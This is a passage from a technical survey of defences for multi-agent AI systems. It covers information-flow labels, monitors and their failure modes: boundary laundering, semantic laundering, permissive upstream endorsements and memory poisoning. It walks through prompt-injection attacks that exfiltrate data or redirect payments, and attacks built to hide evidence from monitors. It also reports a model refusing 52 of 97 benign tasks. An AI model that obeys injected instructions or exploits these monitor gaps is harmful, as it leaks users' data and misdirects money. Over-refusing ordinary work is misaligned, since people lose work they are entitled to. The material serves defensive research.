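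### DelegateGuard: one extra destination

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, measured the effect a small loosening of this kind can have. DelegateGuard monitors agents that delegate work to other agents. A trusted program turns the user's task into a grant, which lists the data labels the agent may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send data to. The grant also states a purpose and limits how many times one agent can delegate to another. An agent that delegates can pass on all or part of its grant but cannot add to it.

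The benchmark has five office workflows, such as summarising a contract and reviewing code. In each, an attacker's instructions reach the agent through a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. The attacker wants the agent to send data to an outside destination, give another agent more authority than the grant allows, or act after the user has withdrawn the grant. This makes 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacks, each with a matching legitimate task.

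Tran-Truong and colleagues kept the monitor, the attacks and the legitimate tasks the same and varied only the grant and the labels. They tried eleven configurations, including these:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded (of 45) | Legitimate tasks blocked (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the permissions the task needs | 0 | 0 |
| One extra external destination | 30 | 0 |
| Missing labels | 0 | 0 |
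| Missing labels and the extra destination | 30 | 0 |
| Purpose too broad | 0 | 45 |
| No permission to send data | 0 | 45 |
| Deeper delegation than the task needs | 0 | 0 |

The extra destination represented one that a deployer might add for convenience. Once the grant included it, there was no longer a basis for the monitor to block an agent from sending data there or from letting another agent do so. The monitor worked correctly throughout, but only the 15 attacks that used a withdrawn grant still failed.

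The figure of 30 follows from the benchmark's design, since two of the three kinds of attack depended on the destination that the grant now included. It is not an estimate of how often an extra destination causes harm in practice. As the last column shows, the extra destination blocked no legitimate tasks, so nobody would notice the mistake in normal use. By contrast, a deployer who forgets to give an agent permission to send data will find out at once, because every task fails.

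Even a minimal grant can still allow leaks when the task requires the agent to publish something. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores a message's content cannot prevent such leaks, because a policy that allows a harmless comment must also allow one that contains a secret but has the same labels and destination. In another of their tests, a filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

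### One rule for all tools or a policy for each

A deployer can apply the same flow rule to every tool or write a separate policy for each one. Girrens and Wang chose a single rule for SPA. They accept that individual policies, like those in CaMeL, can express requirements that a simple label comparison cannot, but they object that the security guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

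The rules that Garby and colleagues list for their banking agent leave a gap. The tool that sends money requires a trusted recipient, and the tool that changes a scheduled payment requires both a trusted recipient and a trusted amount. But the tool that schedules a new payment requires only a trusted amount. The monitor would therefore stop the agent from paying an untrusted account today but let it schedule the same payment for tomorrow. Garby and colleagues deliberately simplified the rules for a proof of concept, and their proofs cover how the language enforces any given policy. A deployer with many tools could easily leave the same gap by accident.

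A single rule for all of a tool's arguments can block legitimate tasks. SPA combines the labels of all the arguments, so if the email tool requires trusted data, an untrusted message body is enough to block an email to a trusted recipient. A separate policy could exempt the body, as FIDES allows. Girrens and Wang themselves suggest separate requirements for each argument to recover some of the tasks that SPA blocks. The Teams policy goes further, because it depends on who is in the channel when the agent sends the message. If policies like these let more legitimate tasks through, deployers have less reason to turn the checks off.

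Even with the single rule, someone has to decide how trusted each tool's inputs must be and how sensitive its results are. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that mistakes in these settings could block safe plans or allow unsafe ones.

A deployer can reduce the number of policies to check by reusing standard ones. Microsoft's gateway, for example, has built-in policies that a deployer can assign to tools instead of writing new ones. A few rules that apply to every tool, such as a ban on sending private data to public destinations, also help. If policies combine by intersection, as in MAPL, a mistake in one tool's policy cannot override those rules.

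## How labels get lost between agents

A policy can only act on the labels that reach the monitor. When one agent hands work to another, the text often arrives without the first agent's labels, so the second agent's monitor applies correct rules to the wrong label. Peters-Gill and colleagues reproduced this failure in a group of agents that each ran CaMeL, a design that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted data.

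### Boundary laundering with three agents

Their system has an orchestrator, which receives the user's request and divides up the work, a database agent that can query records, and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database. The run then goes as follows:

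1. The orchestrator's planning model writes a program that requests the records from the database agent, has a quarantined model summarise them, and passes the summary to the notification agent.
2. The database agent returns the records. Neither agent's planning model sees them, so both plans are the same as in a run without an attack.
3. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into a sentence that asks the notification agent to send it to Julie.
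4. The notification agent takes the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outside address.

This is boundary laundering. The orchestrator's interpreter had recorded that the summary came from a tool, but the call to the notification agent had only one text field and no place for a label. CaMeL treats any text in that field as trusted.

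Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the agents without data-flow policies. A fixed list of allowed recipients might have blocked the email. A label-based policy would not have helped, because the notification agent had received both the summary and the outside address in what it treated as its user's request.

Protecting each agent separately still stops some attacks. In an earlier attack called OMNI-Leak, untrusted public data leads a database agent to query a private database. The attack works only if the agent adds a step to its own plan. CaMeL prevents this, and the attack failed in all five trials.

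### Why secure agents can form an insecure system

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general result for agents arranged in a tree. The user talks only to the root agent, every other agent has one parent, and parents call their children as tools. The system has control-flow integrity if its tool calls stay within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information.

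The proof relies on an expressivity assumption with two parts, in which "tools" include child agents:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some user instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any agent, any two of its tools (which may be the same one) and any arguments to the first, some user instruction makes the agent call the first and then call the second with arguments that depend on the first result.

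The claim is that a system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it on its own. Let A be an agent with such a tool, T. Since A is not the only agent, it has a child or a parent.

If A has a child B, the second part of the assumption implies that some instruction makes A call T and then send B a request that depends on T's result. B plans from that request, so its plan depends on untrusted data.

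If A has a parent P, the first part gives a request q that makes A call T and return the result. The second part, with A as both tools, gives an instruction that makes P send q to A and then send A a second request that depends on the answer. A's second plan therefore depends on untrusted data that A returned in its first answer.

The claim is about what some instruction can cause, so it doesn't imply that most tasks are vulnerable. The proof depends mostly on the second part of the assumption, which grants that a tool's result can flow into another agent's instructions. This is realistic for ordinary agents, since even a request like "summarise this and have it sent" can produce such a flow. The assumption also suggests the remedy, because the proof doesn't apply to a system that forbids such flows.

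### Separate channels in multi-CaMeL

In multi-CaMeL, a parent calls a child with two arguments. The child's planning model reads the first, a message in natural language. The second is a set of named values that the planning model does not see. The child's program fetches these values as it runs, just as it fetches tool results.

In one recorded run from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, the user asks which sensors on a chiller could reveal an overheating compressor. The orchestrator gets a list of 12 sensors from one agent and passes it to a second agent as a variable called "available_sensors". The message tells the second agent only that the list is in that variable, so its planning model writes a program to process the list without having seen any sensor names.

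The orchestrator's instructions tell it to use the second channel for anything derived from a tool, but security does not depend on its compliance. The interpreter that runs its program enforces two rules:

- The message to a child agent must not depend on any tool output.
- Values in the second channel keep their labels and the record of what they depend on.

The first rule is strict, since it excludes even the output of trusted tools, but it is enough to restore control-flow integrity. Each child now plans only from trusted text. Replacing each call to a child in the root agent's plan with that child's plan, and repeating this down the tree, produces a single plan for the whole system that untrusted data did not influence.

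The second rule is needed for data-flow policies. If a policy forbids sending applicants' details outside the company, the notification agent's interpreter can apply the policy only if the details are still labelled as coming from the applicant database.

Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan runs. For example, a parent might send a child one of two fixed messages depending on a tool's result. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation, though it would break the stricter guarantee that Garby and colleagues define for their language.

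### Results on MultiAgentDojo and AssetOpsBench

To test the design, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo by dividing the tools in each of AgentDojo's four suites among two to four specialist agents and adding an orchestrator. The banking tools, for instance, went to separate agents for transactions, files and account settings. The division did not make ordinary tasks harder: unprotected systems completed 71.7% of them on average, compared with 71.0% for single agents. Each of five models then faced 949 attacked tasks in each configuration, with these rates of successful attack:

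| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from protecting each agent separately. The remaining 0.2% amounts to about nine successful attacks in 4,745 attacked runs. Multi-CaMeL's zero in 949 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, so the counts alone barely distinguish it from separate protection. Stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL comes from the type of attack that remained. All the remaining successes were boundary laundering, which its first rule is designed to prevent. The 0.2% may also understate the risk, because AgentDojo's attacks were written for single agents, and attacks aimed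 at the boundaries between agents might succeed more often.

The low rates for the newest models need to be read with care. GPT-5.5's rate was already zero without CaMeL, so this benchmark cannot measure any security benefit from CaMeL for that model, and the zero does not show that the model is immune to attackers who adapt. Fable 5's 1.5% is hard to interpret because the model refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, even with no attack present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associates the benchmark's environment with attacks. Flash Lite, a much weaker model, completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks and may often have failed at the attacker's task because it lacked the ability to complete it.

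They measured the cost to legitimate work on 112 AssetOpsBench tasks, after removing 29 that no agent could complete because the data did not exist. A language model judged whether each task succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
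| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Running CaMeL in each agent lowered scores by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the additional drop from multi-CaMeL was under one point. That drop was larger on MultiAgentDojo's ordinary tasks, where it averaged 8.7 points and reached 15.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

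Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a child agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead. The parent's program then continued without detecting the substitution.

Completion rates can also count poorly done tasks as successes. One MultiAgentDojo task asks the system to read two people's websites and send each of them feedback. In a multi-CaMeL run that Peters-Gill and colleagues present as a success, the planning model wrote compliments about both sites into its program before the system fetched either one. The attack failed, but the feedback wasn't based on the content of the websites.

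### Limits of multi-CaMeL

All these tests ran without data-flow policies, so they provide little evidence about multi-CaMeL's second rule. The guarantee also covers only trees, where each agent has one parent. If an agent had several parents and remembered earlier conversations, untrusted text from one parent's task could influence its plan for another parent's task. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest starting a fresh conversation for each new parent. They leave open how to protect agents that communicate through shared memory or message queues, or that pass information around in a loop, since these systems may have no clear call at which to check the message.

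The software also inherits the flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter. If a tool's output causes the program to skip an assignment, the variable's value depends on that output, but the value could enter a message without the software detecting the dependence.

### Decode-time provenance binding

multi-CaMeL requires every agent to run a special interpreter. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, instead keep the labels in the software layer that carries tool calls and messages, so the agents themselves need no changes. They are concerned with text that a filter cannot read on arrival because it is inside another format, such as an image, until a tool decodes it. Their layer therefore attaches the label when the decoding tool returns its output:

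1. The layer records the output, its label, the tool that produced it and the inputs it depends on. It protects the record with a keyed hash, which works like a signature except that the same secret key creates and verifies it.
2. It gives the agent an identifier for the record. The agent never gets the key and cannot edit the record.
3. If the output is untrusted, the layer marks the agent's whole context. When the agent sends a message through the layer, the mark spreads to the recipient's context.
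4. Before a critical call, such as sending an email, the layer traces everything the arguments depend on. It blocks the call if it finds an untrusted source or if the context has a mark that nobody has cleared.

Yocam and colleagues switched off one component at a time to see which attacks it prevented. Two of the components, the keyed hash and the layer's own records, turned out to do different jobs:

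| Component removed | Direct attack | Genuine label from unrelated data | Forged label sent to another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Keyed hash | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| The layer's own records | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked |

In the attack with a genuine label, a compromised agent reads a harmless configuration file and attaches that file's trusted label to a call prompted by untrusted text. The keyed hash is valid, so only the layer's records show that untrusted text had entered the agent's context. This is a problem between organisations because the customer cannot consult the supplier's records, and a valid signature does not show that the label belongs to the data behind the request.

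The layer also has to carry every message. When one agent decoded untrusted text and sent it to a second agent through the layer, the text kept its mark and the layer blocked the second agent's critical call. Yocam and colleagues list channels outside the layer as "not covered", which is a stated design limit rather than a measured failure. If the first agent paraphrased the text over such a channel, the layer would have no record of it.

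The tests covered only 24 attacks, three legitimate tasks and one small model. One legitimate task, paying an invoice whose number came from a scanned image, succeeded only after an authorised endorsement of that number. By default, the layer labels a tool's output trusted unless the tool is on the list of decoders or one of its inputs was untrusted. An attack that used an unlisted decoder succeeded.

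### SafeFlow's central monitor

A different approach gives one monitor a view of every agent. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of the whole job, in which each task, message and tool call is a node. Its labels mark kinds of risk, such as access to credentials or sending data outside. The system copies these labels along the graph whenever one agent delegates to another, rewrites another's text or sends another a message. The monitor holds irreversible actions until the agents have finished, then looks for forbidden paths in the graph.

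For example, one agent might read a configuration file, a second extract an access token from it, and a third draft an email containing the token to an outside recipient. Each step can look reasonable to a monitor that checks only one agent. The graph connects the token to the recipient, so SafeFlow discards the email. SafeFlow blocked 68 of 86 harmful runs that looked acceptable when examined locally.

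Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks. It reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the system still completed about 91% of benign tasks. These figures cannot be compared with multi-CaMeL's because the tasks differ and some of the harmful goals come from the user's own request.

Dai and colleagues varied which labels could cross between agents and left the rest of the system unchanged. When all seven labels crossed, 12.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 22.8% when only three did. This is direct evidence that losing labels in transit weakens a monitor even when its rules stay the same.

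SafeFlow's rules are fixed, but language models assign the initial labels and reconstruct what each agent was doing. Attacks designed to hide this evidence succeeded 22.7% of the time on average. A missing link in the graph also defeats the rules, because the monitor then treats reading a file and sending an email as unrelated events. Every component must therefore report to the monitor, which is hard to arrange when another company runs some of the agents.

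### Kairos and the black-box agent

The monitor in *Kairos* seals the agent in a virtual machine and checks only the file operations and network requests that cross the boundary, so it needs no reports from inside the agent. FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything in its prompt. If that rule were extended to a black-box agent, so that everything it emits carried the combined label of everything it had read, no labels would be lost, but nearly every action after the first untrusted read would need review.

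*Kairos* therefore applies that rule only to the places where the agent writes data, so saving text to a file and reopening it cannot remove a label. For other actions, the monitor compares values. A value that steers an action, such as an email's recipient, counts as trusted only if it matches one from a trusted source, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. To protect confidentiality, the monitor searches outgoing data for any word or number the agent read from a sensitive source.

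When an agent rewords a value, the monitor fails to recognise it. The monitor then holds a legitimate action for review if the value was trusted, but lets the value out if it was secret. The design relies on agents not deliberately disguising values.

A person or a second language model reviews the actions that the monitor holds. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, the system reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. When the monitor refused actions instead of holding them for review, the attack success rate stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks.

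These tests used single agents. A deployer could put several agents inside one boundary. Losing a label between them would then matter less, because the monitor checks whatever leaves the boundary. But the supplier and the customer would each have their own boundary. If the customer declared the supplier a trusted source, every value in the supplier's messages would count as trusted, including an account number that the supplier's agent had copied from a stranger's email.

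### Semantic laundering

Labels that depend on particular words can disappear even when nobody tries to disguise anything. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call this semantic laundering. If T(t) is the set of labels on a text t, and φ is a rewriting of the text by a language model, semantic laundering occurs when

T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t)

In other words, the new text has lost at least one label, although its meaning still calls for it.

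Suppose an engineering team's log mentions a login fault fixed in Titan, a secret project. One agent summarises this as a fix in the company's flagship project, and another shortens that to an improvement in login security. A filter that looks for the word "Titan" would label the log entry confidential, but neither summary. A marketing agent that has no information about the project could then mention the improvement in an email to customers.

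Wu and Gong attach the label to the source instead of the wording. A program beside each agent adds a signed token that identifies the original record and its restrictions to every outgoing message. Before the marketing agent sends its email, its program queries the engineering department's program to check whether data from that record may leave the company. The answer is only yes or no, so marketing learns nothing else about the project.

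On the paper's benchmark of 200 scenarios, the system scored 0.95 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of violations caught with the share of blocks that were justified. A keyword filter scored 0.65. High scores are fairly easy to get on this benchmark, because 160 of the scenarios are violations and a monitor that blocked everything would score 0.89. The published figures imply that the system blocked roughly a quarter of the 40 legitimate cases. Comparing the system with and without the tokens is more informative, since removing them reduced its score from 0.95 to 0.53.

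Wu and Gong also ran eight models without the monitor, telling each agent only its own department's rules. Agents broke a policy in 13.8% of risky cases with Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest rate, and in 97.5% with GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. Even a careful model cannot follow a restriction that another department knows about but that is missing from the message.

### One policy for every agent

Peters-Gill and colleagues define a multi-agent system as secure under a policy S if it has control-flow integrity and every tool call obeys S. If labels pass between agents intact, each agent's interpreter can enforce S on its own calls, so S can be enforced across the whole system. This works for a company that runs all the agents in the tree, because the company can write S.

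Each of Wu and Gong's departments keeps its own rules and answers questions about its own data, rather than sharing one policy. That suits confidentiality, because the owner of data can reasonably decide who may read it. It suits integrity less well, because the supplier cannot decide for the customer whether an email is reliable enough to change a bank account, and the supplier's own policy may already have endorsed the email before the supplier sent it on. multi-CaMeL would carry the resulting label across unchanged, but its definition of security uses a single policy S, which the two companies have never agreed on.

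## When an upstream agent's policy is too permissive

Even when labels pass between two companies intact, the receiver depends on the decisions that produced them. In the bank-details example, the customer believes the supplier's finance agent about the supplier's own account. That belief is sound only if the supplier is careful about what its agent accepts, which the customer cannot control.

### A run in which every check passes

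Suppose the supplier's policy endorses any email from an address in the company's contacts. The supplier adopted this rule so that carriers and customers could reschedule deliveries without a clerk approving each change. A mistake there costs a phone call, but nobody limited the rule to deliveries. An attacker then breaks into the mailbox of the supplier's outside bookkeeper:

1. The attacker writes from the bookkeeper's address that the supplier has a new bank account.
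2. The supplier's monitor finds the address in the contacts and endorses the email, so the account number becomes trusted.
3. The finance agent puts the number in a message to the customer, with a trusted label and the two companies as permitted readers. Its software signs the message with the finance key.
4. The customer's monitor verifies the signature and confirms that the message is recent and names the customer as recipient.
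5. The monitor finds the finance key on the trusted-source list for the supplier's bank details, so the number stays trusted.
6. The account tool accepts trusted numbers, so the payments agent updates the record. The next payment goes to the attacker.

This message has the same signer, kind of claim and labels as a genuine change of account. Only the account number differs, and none of the three checks tests whether an account number is right. The customer could block the message by removing the finance key from its list, but that would block genuine changes too.

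The attack depended on the supplier's endorsement of the number. If the supplier had left the number untrusted, the customer's monitor would have kept that label and the account tool would have refused the number. The customer would also have treated the email as untrusted if the attacker had sent it to the customer directly. The label arrived exactly as the supplier had sent it, unlike in boundary laundering, where a label disappears between two agents.

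The supplier chose the rule, but the customer's payment was misdirected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists misaligned incentives as a source of new failures when several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, because no single organisation can control the whole system.

### Wrong labels in the Teams policy

Microsoft's policy for posting to a Teams channel fails in a similar way. Like FIDES, the GitHub Copilot CLI prototype that Microsoft describes attaches the label of the agent's whole context to every tool call. If another agent's answer arrives as a tool result wrongly labeled as trusted, the context stays trusted and the policy's first branch allows the message.

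Suppose Alex's agent asks a consultancy's agent for a market digest. The consultancy endorses everything on certain news sites, including readers' comments, and a comment leads Alex's agent to try to post Priya's sales figures. Only Alex and Priya may read the figures, but Marco is also in the channel. The decision depends on which labels reach the monitor:

| Context label | Permitted readers in the label | Branch that applies | Decision |
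|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted (correct) | Alex, Priya (correct) | Marco may not read the message | Ask a person |
| Trusted (wrong) | Alex, Priya (correct) | The context is trusted | Allow |
| Untrusted (correct) | Alex, Priya, Marco (wrong) | Every member may read the message | Allow |

In the second row, the reader list is correct, but the integrity label is wrong about where the text came from. The policy therefore doesn't use the reader list, which causes a leak.

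The third row is a confidentiality failure. It could happen if the figures reached Alex through the sales department's agent, and that agent's policy opened every summary to the whole sales team on the assumption that summaries omit sensitive details. Everyone in the channel would then have permission to read the figures, so the monitor would post them without asking, even from an untrusted context. If the sales department owns the figures, it may be entitled to widen access to them. The error is more serious when an upstream agent widens access to someone else's data. For example, a supplier's agent might release a customer's confidential forecast, and the customer couldn't undo the disclosure once a competitor had read it.

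Both errors can stay hidden for a long time because the agent's context combines the labels of everything it has read. If the agent has also read a web page that its own program labelled untrusted, the context is untrusted whatever the consultancy claimed. If it has read another of Priya's files with the correct list, the intersection of the two lists excludes Marco. The wrong label matters only when nothing else in the context carries the missing restriction, so a deployer could test the agent many times without noticing the error.

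### Why accepted origins add up

The customer's list may contain only one entry for bank details, but that entry can admit data from many origins. For a given kind of claim, let O(a) be the set of origins that agent a's own policy endorses, and let B(a) be the set of agents whose labels a accepts without further checks. Data from an origin can become trusted at a in two ways. Either a endorses the origin itself, or the data arrives already labelled trusted from an agent in B(a). The full set of origins that a accepts is therefore

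E(a) = O(a) ∪ the union of E(b) over all b in B(a)

Each E(b) expands in the same way, so E(a) contains everything endorsed by a, by the agents it believes, by the agents they believe, and so on. If two agents believe each other, the loop adds no origins beyond those each already contributes.

Suppose the customer endorses bank details only from its own finance staff. The supplier endorses its finance system and any known email address, and it believes its bookkeeper's agent. The bookkeeper's agent endorses bank statements and scanned letters. Then

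E(customer) = {finance staff, supplier's finance system, known addresses, bank statements, scanned letters}

The customer reviewed the first origin and perhaps the second. "Known addresses" is also open-ended, since it covers anyone who can send from any of those mailboxes. The set shows what the customer could accept, but the amount of hostile data that arrives depends on what attackers try.

A stricter rule at the customer does not shrink this set of accepted origins if the rule depends only on labels. The number from the finance system and the number from the attacker's email have the same label, so such a rule cannot distinguish them. The account tool already requires trusted data, which is the highest integrity label. The customer could forbid the agent from changing account numbers at all, but this would also block the genuine change. It would limit what accepted data can do, not which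 origins are accepted.

Intersecting policies, as MAPL does, gives less protection here than it may appear to, because intersection narrows only the actions that an agent may take. Each additional agent whose labels the customer believes can only widen the set of origins behind those actions. Blaze and colleagues warn against extending trust automatically, and their warning applies here because the customer never decided to trust the bookkeeper's scanned letters.

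### One weak policy among five

A simple calculation shows how much one permissive agent matters. Suppose a customer believes five upstream agents and an attacker sends one hostile input to each. If agent i wrongly endorses a share pᵢ of hostile inputs, and the agents' mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one input reaches the customer as trusted is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

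| Share of hostile inputs that each agent wrongly endorses | Probability that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1% at all five | 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% |
| 50% at one, 1% at the other four | 1 − 0.5 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 52.0% |
| 50% at one, 0.1% at the other four | 1 − 0.5 × 0.999⁴ ≈ 50.2% |

Making the four careful agents ten times better barely changes the result, because the attacker needs only one agent to endorse the input.

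The percentages are illustrative, and real agents' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since many agents run the same models and copy the same default policies. Even without independence, the probability must lie between the largest individual share and the sum of the shares. That is 1% to 5% for the first row and 50% to 54% for the second, so the conclusion about the weak agent does not depend on independence. Repeated attempts are a bigger concern, because an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts on a single agent with a 1% error rate would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

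A chain of five agents is safer than a single agent if each one judges the data afresh, because a hostile input then has to get past all of them. If each agent instead accepts the previous agent's label, then once one agent endorses an input, the later agents sign it without checking it.

### Four conditions upstream

A wrong label can arrive with a valid signature for several reasons, and they call for different evidence:

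| Condition of the upstream agent | What it looks like in the bank-details example | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | An attacker controls the finance agent or its key | The signature check, if the attacker lacks the key; otherwise an outside report, or sometimes a replay of the agent's work |
| Lying | The supplier knowingly signs a false account number | A conflicting record from someone else, such as the bank |
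| Honest but permissive | The supplier endorses an email that the customer would have doubted | The upstream policy, or a record of where the number came from |
| Honest, with a different meaning for the label | The supplier uses "trusted" for any email whose sender it has authenticated | A comparison of the two companies' definitions |

The customer's trusted-source list can stop messages from a compromised or lying agent only after someone has discovered the problem and removed the agent's entry. The deployer's policy detects none of the four because it takes the label as given.

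A permissive agent is harder to notice than a compromised one because nothing in its records is false. The email came from a known address and the supplier's rule called for endorsement, as a complete log would show. Replaying the agent, as Zhou proposes, would give the same output. Someone would have to examine the rule itself and judge it too loose for bank details, because a signature check can't assess that risk.

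The fourth condition can arise even when both policies are sensible. The supplier may use "trusted" to mean "we know who sent this", while the customer uses it to mean "this may change where we send money". The supplier's label on the bookkeeper's email would then be accurate as long as the email came from the bookkeeper's account. Someone reviewing the supplier's policy for carelessness would find no fault, so the two companies would have to compare what they mean by "trusted" to find the mismatch.

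### Evidence laundering

Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, describe a related failure they call evidence laundering. They begin with an enterprise's agent that renews a cloud service. The provider can authenticate the request, but it cannot see the employee's original instruction or whether retrieved text changed the task along the way. The enterprise can supply a log, but it also controls that log.

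A compromised program could put false evidence into a correctly formed, signed record. It could invent an event, leave out an inconvenient one, or give different accounts to different companies.

Li and Xia separate several properties that a receiver might confuse. Applied to the attacker's account number, they come out as follows:

| Property | Question for the customer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did the supplier's finance agent issue this? | Yes |
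| Integrity | Has it stayed the same since then? | Yes |
| Semantic conformance | Do its fields follow the agreed format and meaning? | Yes, if both companies define "trusted" alike |
| Policy acceptability | Does the customer's policy accept it? | Yes |
| Evidentiary sufficiency | Does the record support changing where money goes? | No |
| Legal effect | Who bears the loss? | It depends on the contract and the law |

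The three checks test whether the data comes from the claimed signer, whether it has been altered and whether the policy accepts it, but not whether the evidence for it is sufficient. In this design, the customer has in effect assumed that a listed signer and a trusted label are enough.

Li and Xia argue that when a claim crosses between organisations, the receiver needs some basis beyond the producer's own signature, in proportion to what is at stake. They apply this when three conditions hold: the claim depends on evidence or authority that more than one organisation controls; the receiver must be able to act without letting the producer decide both the claim and the evidence for it; and the claim must remain checkable after a failure, a revocation or a dispute. The account number meets all three, the last because a dispute would begin as soon as the genuine supplier asked why it had not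 been paid.

Li and Xia's argument concerns a compromised producer that signs false evidence. It also applies to a permissive producer, whose evidence is true but whose conclusion is unsafe. In both cases, the supplier sets the test for "trusted", applies it and reports the result, and the customer sees only the result. Li and Xia offer a conceptual framework and did not build or test a system, so their work supports the reasoning but doesn't show how often such failures happen.

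### Poison through a trusted tool

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested what happens when false data reaches an agent through an intermediary that the agent trusts. The agent's memory holds a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses, and updates the probabilities as new statements arrive. Each statement has a reliability between 0 and 1:

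reliability = min(provenance, content)

The provenance score is based on the channel a statement came through, and the content score on how confident its wording is. Taking the lower of the two prevents confident wording, which an attacker controls, from raising a statement above its channel's score. When Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative tone, the content scorer gave them an average of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones.

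In the main simulation, four trusted statements established a fact, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false statements through a channel with a provenance score of 0.2. The false value never replaced the true one in 400 trials at each setting. It always did when the memory kept the latest statement, and it also did when the memory followed the majority and there were at least ten false statements.

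When there are two possible values, a statement of reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it asserts by r / (1 − r). At 0.2 the factor is 0.25, so repeating a false claim makes the memory less likely to accept it. At 0.5 the factor is 1 and repetition has no effect. Above 0.5, the memory will accept a false claim if it is repeated enough times. This fits Singh's finding that the defence holds for channel scores up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

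Singh then sent the same false statements through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data. When the statements were given the tool's high score, the attack succeeded every time, as it had with no defence. If the tool's score were 0.9, for example, each false statement would multiply the odds by nine, and five of them would outweigh four true statements of the same reliability. When the statements kept the low score of their untrusted origin, the success rate returned to zero.

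Singh states that an oracle assigned the provenance scores behind that zero, meaning that the experiment supplied the right answers. Singh leaves tracking data through trusted tools to future work. The same contrast appears in a small coding assistant that Singh built around one repository, where a "taint-tracked variant" resisted the false statement that had passed through the tool. The experiments therefore show what a memory could do given each statement's true origin, but not that software can find that origin after another company's agent has summarised, combined and re-sent the data.

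The failure at 100% generalizes more easily to other systems because it needs only a receiver that scores data by its immediate sender. Singh's tests are synthetic, so the percentage describes how the mechanism behaves and doesn't estimate how likely a real attack is to work.

They also found that when a correct update arrived through a channel with a score of 0.3, the memory gave it too little weight, and accuracy on the tests with conflicting statements fell from 100% to 54% on average. This helps explain permissive policies, because a deployer whose agent kept ignoring correct updates would be tempted to raise the channel's score. Every downstream agent that relied on that agent's labels would then be exposed to false statements from the channel.

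### Email forwarding as a precedent

The evidence about agents so far, including DelegateGuard's extra destination and the attack through GitHub issues, comes from constructed tests and demonstrations. Email offers evidence from deployed systems, because mail operators have long had to decide whether to believe another company's report that a message passed its checks.

The standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC let a receiving mail server test whether a message comes from the domain in its "From" line. SPF lets a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM lets it sign its messages. DMARC requires the domain in the "From" line to match one that SPF or DKIM has verified, and it lets the domain's owner ask receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

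Forwarded mail often fails these tests. The forwarder's server may not be on the original domain's list, and a mailing list that adds a footer invalidates the signature. A receiver would lose legitimate mail if it enforced the rules strictly, so it has a reason to rely on the forwarder's assurances.

*The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol*, which Andersen, Long and colleagues (2019) published as an experimental specification, puts that word into a signed form. Each participating mail handler does the following:

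1. It checks the message on arrival and records the results.
2. It signs the message as it sends it on, including any changes it has made.
3. It adds a seal, which is a signature over its own record and those of all earlier handlers.

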